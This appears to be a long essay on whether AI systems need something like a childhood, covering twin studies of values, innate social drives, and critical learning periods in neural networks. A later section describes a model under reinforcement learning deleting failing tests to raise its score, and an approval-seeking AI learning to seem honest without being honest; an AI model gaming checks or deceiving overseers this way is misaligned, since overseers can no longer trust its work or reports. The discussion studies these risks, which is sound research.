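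### How twin studies divide up the differences

Parents pass on both their genes and their way of life, so a family resemblance could come from either. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* cites a finding that the values of parents and their sons correlated at 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Shared genes could produce this correlation, although the researchers who found it took it as a sign that parents' behaviour shapes their sons' values.

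Adoption separates the influence of genes from that of upbringing, since an adopted child gets genes from one set of parents and a home from another. Researchers can also compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike, the reason is presumably their extra shared genes.

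The standard method splits the differences between people into three parts. Heritability, written h², is the part that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², is whatever makes people raised in the same home alike apart from their genes. The remainder, e², covers everything that makes even identical twins in one home differ. The correlation between identical twins (r<sub>MZ</sub>) is therefore h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins (r<sub>DZ</sub>) is ½h² + c². Solving these two equations gives:

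- h² = 2(r<sub>MZ</sub> − r<sub>DZ</sub>)
- c² = 2r<sub>DZ</sub> − r<sub>MZ</sub>
- e² = 1 − r<sub>MZ</sub>

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled practically every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits. For social values, the correlation was 0.49 between identical twins and 0.41 between fraternal twins. These figures give a heritability of 2 × (0.49 − 0.41) = 0.16 and a shared environment component of 2 × 0.41 − 0.49 = 0.33, leaving a remainder of 0.51. By this estimate, about a third of the variation in people's social values is associated with the home they grew up in. The estimate is rough because the fraternal correlation is based on only 45 traits.

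Social values are unusual in this respect. Across all traits, the correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which puts heritability at 0.60 and the shared environment at only 0.04. The original studies reported an average of 0.17 for the shared environment. Polderman and colleagues explain that researchers choose a statistical model after seeing their twin correlations. When the formula would make the shared environment negative, they leave it out of the model and it counts as zero, which raises the average.

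The method assumes that growing up together makes identical and fraternal twins equally alike. If parents treat identical twins more similarly, the formula counts some of the home's effect as genetic. Heritability also describes a group, not an individual, so a figure of 0.16 does not mean that a sixth of a person's honesty is genetic.

### Personality and personal values

For personality, Polderman and colleagues found correlations of 0.47 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. These imply a heritability of 0.48 and a shared-environment effect of −0.01, which is effectively zero. Sisters who grew up together are about as similar in temperament as their genes would suggest, and their shared upbringing adds hardly anything to that similarity. The data pool all ages, but most of the studies were of adults, and across all traits the shared environment mattered less after adolescence.

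The true figure for personality could be a little above zero. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. One possible reason is that some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, which identical twins share completely and other relatives mostly do not. Such effects can lower twin-study estimates of the shared environment. If the shared environment explains a share c² of the differences in personality, gene combinations explain a share d², and fraternal twins have a quarter of the combination effects in common, the formula for the shared environment gives c² − ½d². A shared environment that explained 5% of the differences would then be estimated at zero if gene combinations explained 10%.

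Psychologists have also used questionnaires to ask twins directly about their values, such as how much they care about helping others compared with getting ahead. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of this kind and found that the shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes. The remainder, meaning everything other than genes and the shared environment, contributed to every type of value.

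The pattern is already visible in childhood. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 0.34 for values concerning tradition and novelty and 0.49 for those concerning care and ambition. *Values in middle childhood* used pictures to question 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Only one of its four types of value, openness to change, showed an effect of the shared environment, which accounted for 19% of the variation.

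These results seem to conflict with Polderman and colleagues' correlations, which imply that the shared environment explains a third of the variation in social values. This is most likely because their category is broader and includes religion, for which they separately report a pattern that points to the shared environment.

Kandler and colleagues (2016) added parents to a twin study of values and concluded that children's values resemble their parents' mainly because they share genes. If a father and daughter both put loyalty above success, the reason is probably their shared genes rather than his teaching. The largest influence in the study was again the remainder, which is hard to interpret because it combines friends, teachers and illnesses that only one twin had with measurement error. A seven-year-old may choose a different picture if tested again a few days later.

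### Religion and politics after leaving home

Upbringing has its clearest effects on religion. For *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (2005), Koenig, McGue and colleagues studied 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins from Minnesota, aged about 33. The men answered nine questions, such as how often they prayed and attended services, both for the present and for when they were growing up. The last three columns below show the formula's results for their answers and for the correlations for personality and social values.

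| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Religiousness while growing up | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Religiousness at about 33 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Koenig and colleagues found a sharper contrast with a fuller statistical model. The shared environment explained 56% of the differences in religiousness in youth but 18% in adulthood, while the share explained by genes rose from 12% to 44%. The men also became less similar to their parents. Their religiousness correlated at about 0.75 with that of each parent while they were growing up, but at about 0.35 by their thirties, although they thought their parents had hardly changed.

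Adults may misremember their youth, and two brothers may do so in the same way. But Koenig and colleagues cite several studies that questioned teenagers directly, and these also found strong effects of the home and weak effects of genes. Separately, the formula may overstate the influence of the home, because religious people tend to marry each other. The twins' ratings of their mothers and fathers correlated at almost 0.8. When parents are alike in a heritable trait, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula counts the resulting extra similarity as shared environment.

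Political attitudes follow a similar course. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) found no genetic influence on them in childhood or adolescence. Family influence grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Genetic influence was sizeable among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and it then stayed steady through adult life.

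This is awkward for the premise that values acquired early are hard to remove. Religion is about the most deliberate moral teaching that parents attempt. They start it early, make it harder by stages and surround it with affection, yet most of its effect on the differences between people has disappeared by their thirties. Part of the decline may occur because parents no longer take their children to church, which made them look religious whether or not they cared about it. But Koenig and colleagues also looked separately at inward matters, such as prayer and the importance of faith, and found much the same change.

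Upbringing has some lasting influence on political and religious attitudes. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) quotes the abstract of a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Parents still influenced their children's attitudes apart from any genes they shared, most of all on general political orientation and equality. In the Minnesota study, the influence of the home on adult religiousness was largely the same influence as in youth, but smaller. Byrnes can fairly cite this decline to support his view that later life outweighs childhood.

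### Praise and inherited callousness

Parenting seems unlikely to have much effect on callous-unemotional traits, the lack of guilt and empathy that the Bucharest researchers measured. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins between the ages of 7 and 16. They found that genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting level of these traits.

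An adoption study nevertheless found that parents can make a difference to the children most at risk. The Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 American children whose adoptive parents took them in at a median age of two days, so their biological mothers had almost no chance to influence them except through genes and pregnancy. Researchers asked the biological mothers about their own serious antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, they watched adoptive mothers in the first 334 families tidy up with their toddlers for three minutes and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers reported on the toddlers' callous-unemotional behaviour.

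Adopted toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had behaved more antisocially, but this inherited risk had almost no effect when their adoptive mothers praised them a lot. A biological mother who was one standard deviation more antisocial predicted a toddler 0.24 standard deviations more callous when the adoptive mother gave little praise, and 0.01 when she gave a lot. Praise also predicted less callous behaviour after the researchers accounted for how callous the toddlers had been at 18 months, which makes it less likely that pleasant toddlers were simply attracting more praise.

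The study measured praise for tidying up over three minutes, though it is often taken as evidence about warmth. The mothers whose behaviour was being studied also provided the ratings, few of the toddlers had serious problems, and nobody knows yet what they will be like at thirty. The review *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a companion study of the same children in which very positive parenting weakened another inherited risk, a fearless temperament.

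A much larger study of adult conduct did not find this kind of protection. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarises research by Kendler and colleagues on 18,070 adoptees. Crime among their biological relatives raised an adoptee's odds of a conviction by about half, and crime in the adoptive family raised them by 30 to 40%. The adoptive family's effect was about the same whatever risk the adoptee had inherited. A conviction is a crude measure of values, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the toddlers' benefit will last.

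Parents can affect callousness even when twin studies attribute three quarters of the differences in it to genes. Suppose callousness appears only in children who have both an inherited risk and a mother who seldom praises them. Identical twins share both, so either both become callous or neither does. Fraternal twins share the mother but often not the risk, so they turn out less alike. The twin formula then attributes the whole effect to genes, although more praise from the mother would have prevented the callousness.

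Parents may also treat two siblings differently, and the effects of that are counted in the formula's remainder. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 review of early conduct problems, describes research on identical twins whose parents treated them differently. The twin who was treated more harshly tended to be more aggressive and more callous, while the twin who got less warmth tended only to be more callous. A small shared-environment effect therefore means that parents do little to make their children alike, though they may still affect each child a good deal.

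### Heritability and shard theory

AI alignment researchers have argued over what the heritability of values implies about how people acquire them. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, people learn their values within a lifetime, starting from "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". For example, a toddler who enjoys her grandmother's laugh repeats whatever caused it, and over thousands of such episodes she comes to care about her grandmother, without needing a gene that encodes "grandmother".

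The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized the theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022) for treating the mind as too much like a blank slate. He pointed out that even abstract values, such as political, religious and moral ones, are moderately heritable, and that the family environment explains much less. He also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and learning did the rest, genetic influence should shrink as people gain experience, but for many traits it grows.

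Byrnes replied that he would expect this growth from a learner with inborn rewards. He imagines Alice, whose genes dispose her to find authoritarian ideas appealing but who never encounters any in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she reads more, meets more people, and comes across such ideas, which appeal to her. Her genes affected her politics by changing what she found rewarding, and this took twenty years of experience. Pope replied that he would have guessed genes explain about half of the differences in values. His theory concerns how they do so and does not predict a particular figure.

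The replies seem right about heritability. If Alice had an identical twin, the two might read different books in different cities and still both end up authoritarian. A twin study would attribute this to genes, even though each had learned it for herself. High heritability is therefore compatible with people learning all their values. Miller's evidence counts against the simpler idea that a teacher can give a child whatever values they like, because children take to some lessons much more readily than to others.

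Genes may also explain part of the stability that the necessity view attributes to childhood. According to *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, much of the stability of callous-unemotional traits as children develop is genetic. A woman of fifty has the same genes she had at five. If they make her enjoy other people's company, they keep doing so, and she may remain fond of people for that reason rather than because her parents taught her well.

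### What every home has in common

Twin and adoption studies cannot show that children can acquire stable values without an upbringing, because they only compare different homes, and every child studied grew up in one.

Hecker (2012), in *Inheriting our politics, part 1*, uses height to explain the difficulty. In rich countries, most differences in height are genetic. Food still affects growth, but nearly everyone there now gets enough of it, so it no longer explains why one person is taller than another.

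Care may work in the same way. Suppose a child develops a conscience if an adult pays attention to her for at least an hour a day, and develops none otherwise. Researchers study a thousand homes in which children get between two and ten hours. Attention will explain none of the differences in the children's consciences, although none of the children would have had a conscience without it. On this threshold reading, children need a minimum of care, and differences above that minimum have little effect.

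The samples make such a result more likely. Agencies vet adoptive parents, and the adoptive families in the American toddler study typically earned over $100,000 a year. Families in serious trouble are less likely to volunteer for twin research. Comparing homes within a country also can't show the effect of what they all provide, such as a language, schools and laws against assault. Only about 6% of the twin studies that Polderman and colleagues collected came from Asia, Africa and South America combined.

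Twin studies also can't explain the values that matter most for AI, which are the ones nearly everyone shares. These studies look for the sources of differences between people, so if practically everyone in a sample thinks it wrong to torture a child for fun, there is almost no difference to explain. In questionnaires about values, people mostly rank things that nearly everybody wants to some degree, like security and achievement. Their answers can help explain why one sister is more ambitious than the other, but not why both would refuse to kill someone for a promotion.

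The British study of Romanian adoptees found that risk rose steeply after six months in an institution, which fits the threshold reading fairly well. But the risk was mostly of problems that don't involve values, so a threshold for conscience is still a guess.

The constraint view explains the twin results equally well. If an upbringing mainly keeps children safe and fed while they mature, any home that does this is enough, and children will take their values from their own inclinations and the world outside. Even the threshold reading fits the constraint view, because it leaves open whether the minimum protects an infant's brain or teaches a lesson that every learner needs. To settle this, researchers would need to learn what the minimum consists of, which is hard to learn from homes that all exceed it.

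The twin results are harder to reconcile with the idea that stable values require especially good parenting. Ordinary parents differ widely in warmth, patience and skill, yet most of their children grow up to be decent. If an AI needs a substitute for childhood, the substitute may not have to be very refined. But a model trained without any substitute falls outside the range of homes these studies compared, so they are not evidence that it will turn out equally well.

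## Whether care works only on a learner with the right innate drives

A third position holds that care works on children because they are born with innate drives, meaning built-in sources of reward and aversion, such as pleasure in being liked. The same care would do little for a learner without these drives. This position rejects an assumption shared by the necessity and constraint views, that an upbringing has effects of its own which a learner either needs or can do without. If it is right, an upbringing would not be enough by itself to produce good values, but it would do more than compensate for immaturity.

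Turing relied on the opposite guess: he hoped that a child's mind contained very little at birth. Drechsler and Plump point out that he still saw the child program and its education as closely linked parts of one problem. The third position is about how much the child program has to contain.

### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, set out the position in 2008 using an old science-fiction show he had heard about. In the show, the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry a lever off its bridge and take it back to their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. Yudkowsky named this mistake the "Detached Lever Fallacy", because a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls.

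He thought that people who propose raising an AI in a loving family make the same mistake. His argument has five steps:

1. Children tend to answer kindness with kindness. This is a conditional response, because it depends on how others treat them.
2. A conditional response needs more machinery than an unconditional one.
3. In humans, natural selection built this machinery over millions of years.
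4. An AI has no such machinery unless its designers put it there.
5. Designers who could make an AI that becomes kind when people raise it kindly could more easily make one that is kind however they raise it.

Yudkowsky illustrates step 2 with fur. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs all the machinery to grow fur, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the two. Someone who sees the fur appear after the cold arrives may attribute it entirely to the cold. Similarly, people overlook the machinery behind kindness because it is much the same in nearly every child, while parents differ visibly. Twin studies have the reverse problem, since they cannot detect the effect of anything that every home provides.

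Children's innate learning machinery also does more than copy its surroundings. Children who hear only a makeshift mixture of languages grow up speaking a new language with a full grammar. Soviet schools tried hard to turn children into selfless workers and failed.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible, and the Bucharest trial fits them. The children in the trial presumably had ordinary drives, but many did not get the care those drives respond to, and on average they ended up more callous.

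Step 5 is weaker because a coat of fur is the same every winter, while kindness may mean telling one friend the truth and leaving another alone. Language is a better comparison. Human genes equip a child to learn any language, and building in French would presumably take far more genetic information. Designers might likewise find it easier to build a learner that can become kind than to specify kindness in advance.

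Step 4 is less convincing now, because language models learn their reactions from examples instead of having them programmed. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line, and asked whether anyone would write the code for a sullen teenager. A model that learns from examples could acquire a conditional response that no designer put there.

### A rock, a wolf and a chess program

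Byrnes defends the view that care works only on a learner with the right innate drives by considering attempts to raise things other than human children. A rock just sits there. A wolf learns a great deal and comes from a social species, but people who raise one from birth with every kindness may still get hurt. A dog raised in the same house usually turns out affectionate. Since the household is the same, the difference must come largely from the animals.

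His third example is a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard. It then plays against itself day and night for ten years, using the method of AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. The program becomes far better at chess than a child, but it learns only which positions are good. The mother could read to it every evening without changing its goal.

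All three differ from a child in many ways besides their drives. Byrnes's last example is closer to a child. He imagines an AI that works exactly like the brain of a human sociopath, in a humanlike body, with loving parents and a place at the local school. He expects it to grow into an adult who hurts people for fun.

This example assumes that care makes almost no difference to such a child. Byrnes bases this assumption on twin and adoption research, but the adoption study of praise described earlier suggests, though its measures were rough, that care can affect some children with weak social drives and that they need more of it.

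### Instincts plus experience

Byrnes sums up his own proposal as a formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified:

appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values

Multiplication might be a better image than addition, since no amount of experience does anything for the rock.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) outlines the theory of the brain behind this formula. A "learning subsystem" builds up knowledge during life, while a "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies the drives. Byrnes thinks an adult's learned knowledge is too complicated to decipher directly. He would instead work out the drives, edit them, install them in an AI and let it learn the rest. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains why animals have so many drives. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything,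 so it gets earlier rewards for things like warmth, play, bonding and mimicry. The article calls these rewards a "scaffold", which means that some of a child's scaffolding is innate.

One such drive is the wish to be liked or admired. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that this wish is innate, since very young children crave admiration even when it brings them no practical benefit. Adults do too, and Byrnes says he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

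It is hard to see how genes could produce this drive. Suppose Rita implies that you are stupid. Your genes can't encode who she is, because you learned that during your life. Byrnes finds a simple solution in newly hatched geese, which will follow a boot or a box if they see it instead of their mother. He suggests that a crude built-in detector picks out something roughly motherlike and trains another circuit to recognise that particular object.

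Byrnes proposes that, in people, thinking about someone else's experience briefly activates some of the same reactions as having it. For example, you cringe slightly when you watch a man take a punch in the stomach. A built-in circuit could respond to this faint reaction without containing any concept of the man. The same reaction could also produce envy, or pleasure in an enemy's pain, so the response need not be kind. Byrnes presents these mechanisms as sketches, so they show how social drives could work, not that they do work this way.

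In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks which drives an AI should have. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Byrnes warns that this drive alone could lead a very powerful AI to strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you, and it grows into pride and into respect for social norms. He would leave out the drives to enjoy enemies' suffering and to pick fights.

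A learner can win someone's approval without adopting their standards, which is a problem for the premise that attachment gives it a reason to adopt them. An AI that wants Hugh's approval gets it whenever it seems honest to Hugh, whether or not it is honest. Byrnes expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty. Griffiths's daughter similarly found that she could earn praise by spilling the crumbs again. Byrnes would rather start from something the AI dislikes for its own sake, such as being confused. That dislike might grow into pride in getting things right and telling other people the truth. Building such an AI is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail.

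### After the AI leaves home

Byrnes compares an AI to a grown child who moves to a distant city and drops the parents' ways, and this comparison follows from the same theory. If an AI keeps learning, its drives affect both what it takes from its upbringing and which of those lessons it keeps.

Suppose a mother praises her daughter for sharing. The mother sees the same behaviour whether the girl enjoys only the praise or also enjoys seeing her friends pleased. But a girl who enjoys only the praise may stop sharing once she moves out, while one who also enjoys seeing her friends pleased will still find sharing rewarding when she is thirty.

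Byrnes still thinks childhood matters, partly because an AI might make its early desires permanent by rewriting its own code. A supporter of the necessity view might welcome permanent early values, but Byrnes finds it unacceptable either to lock values in or to leave them open. If developers do not lock in values such as the wrongness of torture, they cannot predict what an AI will want after radical changes in technology and in its own understanding. Locking them in prevents moral growth and produces an AI that may break when the world changes.

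The argument about continual learning applies less directly to current language models, because developers usually fix their weights before release. These models could instead lose earlier values during the last stages of training, much as a grown child might forget the parents' ways after moving to a distant city.

### Drives first, then a family

Jilk and colleagues accept that an upbringing depends on innate drives, and they would install social instincts in an AI before raising it in a family. Their 2017 paper concerns "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the essential computations of human thought. They suggest that social drives may be essential to its intelligence as well as its friendliness. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they prefer this kind of AI because people know a lot about human drives and can use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the training.

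In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk adds that no reward formula could capture human interests, so he wants an AI "educated and reared much like a human child". Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose a similar order for robots in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*. A robot's morality would start from internal values that arise from its own body, and its moral principles would then develop through dealings with others. Even Mossakowski and Grass, who stress parenting far more than drives, assume an "initial alignment" that gives the AI suitable dispositions before parenting begins.

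Byrnes agrees that the right innate drives are necessary but doubts that a family is, partly because the anthropologist David Lancy found that adults in most cultures rarely teach children directly, and do so mainly to manage their behaviour. If an AI learned from videos instead, developers could choose whom it admires by marking some of the people in them as admirable. Parents cannot choose whom a teenager admires, and he may admire the most violent boy in his class.

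Giving an AI human drives has its own risks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that a brain-inspired system could be less safe than an exact copy of a brain, because it might lack the copy's safeguards. Human drives have only ever operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, so Byrnes does not assume they would make an AI behave like a person. The review mentions a more modest way to use what we know about drives, without building a brainlike AI. A machine could take values common to all mammals as its starting assumption and learn the details from human behaviour.

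### Octopuses with human values

Viteri argues that the learner's original design matters much less than Byrnes thinks. He claims that for a capable enough AI, "nurture" (the training data and procedure) matters more than "nature" (things like the network's structure and learning method).

Viteri's main reason is that only a small range of minds work well. Different image-recognition networks, for example, develop similar detectors for curves. He thinks values are under the same pressure to converge, because they are built out of concepts. He imagines a history in which octopuses invented modern AI. They would first have needed computers, chip factories, worldwide supply chains and a way to agree on prices, all of which require cooperation in huge numbers. He expects they would have reasonably human values by then.

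Cooperation on that scale probably requires trust, but only among those who cooperate. The merchants, insurers and shipbuilders behind the Atlantic slave trade, for example, trusted one another across an ocean. Viteri admits that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also coordinate very well, and that he has not yet shown that cooperation leads to human values.

Byrnes objected that this scenario assumes a learner with suitable motives. Viteri conceded that programmers must put something in, but argued that it could be "quite light-handed". He suggested that they could arrange how the AI interacts with its surroundings and let it learn what to value. He considered a written list of principles, like the one Anthropic adopted, heavy-handed.

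In the comments, he sketched an example he called the kindergarten phase, in which several language models would learn from texts with overlapping content and send one another messages. Each could learn faster with the others' help, and a model that lied would lose that help, so the models would benefit from being honest even though nobody had programmed them to be.

Byrnes objected that some sociopaths communicate more than most people. Viteri replied that competition removes sociopathy to the extent that it harms others. But the kindergarten rewards honesty only towards those whose help a model needs. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers may still cheat a tourist. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI might come to see all humans as people whose help it doesn't need, and so have no reason to be honest with them.

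Viteri accepted that an AI resembling a sociopath raised in a loving home would turn out badly. He narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, though he did not know where that level was. Byrnes answered that cruel people can be extremely competent, and cited Hitler's skill at manipulating others. Viteri's revised claim is hard to test until someone specifies the level of competence and what it means for nurture to matter more.

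### Learning from people who had childhoods

The learners in Byrnes's examples all start with nothing human in them or with the wrong human dispositions. A language model is different because it learns to predict text written by adults, most of whom had parents, teachers and friends. It may therefore acquire what millions of people gained from their childhoods without having one itself.

The text also contains the conditional responses that Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to build. In letters, novels and arguments online, people often soften when someone is kind to them and harden when someone insults them. A network that predicts such text well has to learn these patterns, so care may come to work on it. It would also learn ugly responses, such as teenage sullenness, without anyone programming them, because thousands of sullen teenagers have posted their thoughts online.

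Byrnes told Viteri that an AI trained to imitate children might well behave like a child, but for a different reason. A child says "I'm hungry" because she is hungry, while an AI that learned by predicting videos of a family would say it when people in the videos usually do. If its designers added a signal for its own hunger, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal does not help predict what anyone else will do. A model could similarly learn that a good friend would cancel her holiday to sit with a dying man, without the man's loneliness mattering to it.

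He also pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full language that emerged among people who had never been exposed to one. Human brains evidently contribute something to language that imitation does not supply. But language also supports the other side, because a language model learns excellent grammar by copying. If kindness works like grammar, it may make no practical difference where a model got it.

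### When further training rewards something else

Kindness and honesty differ from grammar in one important way. Later training seldom rewards bad grammar, but it can easily reward dishonesty.

Suppose a programmer earns a bonus each time she fixes a faulty program and it passes its tests. She could also get the bonus by deleting the tests that fail. Each time she considers this, she imagines her colleagues finding out and feels ashamed. Her employer controls the bonus but not the shame, so she has a motive to be honest that the bonus cannot remove.

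A model that has learned to imitate honest programmers may also leave the tests alone at first. If reinforcement learning then scores it only on tests passed, and it happens to delete one, the higher score makes deletion more likely next time. The training gradually changes the settings that produced the honest behaviour, and the model may have no equivalent of shame to counteract this. The main objection to relying on imitated values is that they may describe what a good person would do without giving the model any lasting incentive to do it.

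The contrast with people isn't sharp. Shame fades with repetition, so an employee who deletes a test every week may eventually stop feeling it. Developers also choose what later training rewards. They can have another AI system judge whether a repair was honest, which would partly substitute for a drive for approval.

A judge of this kind has a problem that Byrnes raises about any source of verdicts on what is good or honest. If the verdicts keep shaping the AI, it will eventually meet new situations in which they no longer match what the designers meant. If the verdicts stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Human drives have this problem too, since people can learn to get the pleasure of approval from flatterers.

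Experiments on value training could test how easily imitated values give way. To test the role of drives, researchers could take two copies of a model that has learned honesty from text and reward both for something that dishonesty makes easier. One copy would also receive a steady reward for honesty, standing in for a drive. If only that copy stayed honest, imitation alone would not have been enough under that pressure. If both stayed honest, the values learned from people who acquired theirs in childhood would have lasted without a drive to support them.

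## Whether early experience has a lasting advantage over later experience

Even without a drive to support it, a value might last because the learner acquired it early. This is part of the basis for premise 4 of the argument for the necessity view, that values built up in childhood are harder to remove than values added to a finished mind. Early values would have that advantage if childhood were a sensitive period for them, a span of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. Language is the familiar example. A girl who moves from Seoul to Lyon at four will probably end up speaking French like her classmates, while her mother may keep a Korean accent for life.

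### Why a sensitive period ends

A sensitive period could end on a biological timetable. The human brain removes many little-used connections between its cells, especially in late childhood and adolescence, and the mother's brain is long past that stage.

Alternatively, learning itself could make later learning harder. The mother has spent thirty years tuning her hearing to Korean, and much of what she understands depends on it, so changing it now could disrupt that understanding. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, describe an older proposal for how this might happen in an artificial network. The units of a new network give outputs near the middle of their range, where a mistake changes the network's settings a lot. Training pushes the outputs towards the extremes, where the same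 mistake changes the settings much less.

In people, the effects of ageing and experience are hard to separate because a brain ages as it gains experience. A network does not age, so only the explanation based on experience would carry over to machines by itself. However, as training goes on, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each error. This could also produce a sensitive period, so anyone who finds one in a network has to check that the falling learning rate did not cause it.

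### Blurred pictures

A cataract in a baby's eye can impair sight permanently, even if surgeons remove it. How well the child then sees depends on how early the cataract appeared and how long it lasted. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated this in a network that learned to recognise objects in small photographs. They blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After a certain number of epochs, or passes through the training pictures, they switched to sharp pictures and trained the network for 160 more.

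If the training pictures stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp pictures, and at worst it made three times as many errors. The researchers also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did most harm when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started late. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days show a similar pattern.

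A falling learning rate did not explain the result, since the same thing happened, more slowly, when the rate stayed constant. It also happened in networks of other designs, including one that classified handwritten digits.

Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or wrong labels recovered quickly, with no lasting harm. Training first on random noise instead of pictures did some damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail. Similarly, animals raised in the dark can suffer less lasting damage than animals raised in the light with one eye covered.

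To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers measured its Fisher information. The Fisher information of a setting measures how much the network's answers change when that setting is changed slightly. If it is low, the network could almost do without that setting. The sum over all the settings measures how much the network's answers depend on its present connections.

This sum rose steeply and then fell, even though the network's accuracy was still slowly improving. Blur did the most harm at about the time the sum was highest. A network first trained on blurred pictures relied heavily on its last layers, which deal with the picture as a whole. It shifted some of the work to the middle layers, which handle finer detail, if sharp pictures arrived early enough, but those layers stayed underdeveloped if sharp pictures arrived after the sum had fallen. Achille and colleagues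 suggest that animal brains may likewise lose connections because learning has settled, rather than learning settling because connections are lost.

### Networks that only multiply

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network with a sensitive period. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, so a stack of layers can do nothing that a single layer could not do. But the stack learns differently. If a network has D layers and has learned some pattern in the data with strength σ, that strength grows at a rate of

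D × σ^(2 − 2/D) × (the push from the remaining error).

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so a pattern's growth does not depend on how strong it already is. With three layers, the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern eight times as strong as another grows 16 times as fast under the same push. A pattern that gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead, especially in deeper networks.

The researchers gave one such network two channels, like two eyes, and blocked one of them early in training. The open channel learned everything, and the blocked one learned nothing even after they unblocked it. Blocking it late in training made almost no difference. When they also stopped the open channel from learning one particular pattern, the other channel learned that pattern and no others. A 1972 animal experiment had found a similar result after damage to part of the good eye.

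In another task, the network had to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers given only 2,000 of them, much as a film site predicts ratings that a customer has not given. If the network first trained for long enough on a more complicated table, it became permanently worse at completing the original, simpler table. Training first on an equally simple or simpler table did no harm.

Networks with only one layer showed no such effect, but they never had the ability to fill in unseen numbers, so they could not lose it. The effect also disappeared in deeper networks when the researchers revealed 3,000 or 4,000 of the numbers. With few examples, many different answers fit, and the network's earlier training determines which one it learns. That influence disappears once there are enough examples to determine the answer.

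### A second language learned late

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models learned both languages together from the start, while others learned English only after they had finished with the first language. Unlike people who start a language late, the models that started English late learned it as well as the others or better.

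People who emigrate as adults also rarely forget their first language. The models lost almost all of theirs when their training switched entirely to English, and they still lost much of it when they had been given eight times as much training in it before the switch. They kept it only if training in it continued alongside English.

To produce a human pattern, the researchers had to reduce the models' flexibility deliberately. When the first language was finished, they changed what training was trying to minimise to

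(errors in English) + λ × (penalty for changing settings that mattered for the first language).

The penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for the first language, as measured by Fisher information. With the penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned English worse, so they showed both human effects together. A strong penalty preserved the first language almost completely but left the models barely able to learn English.

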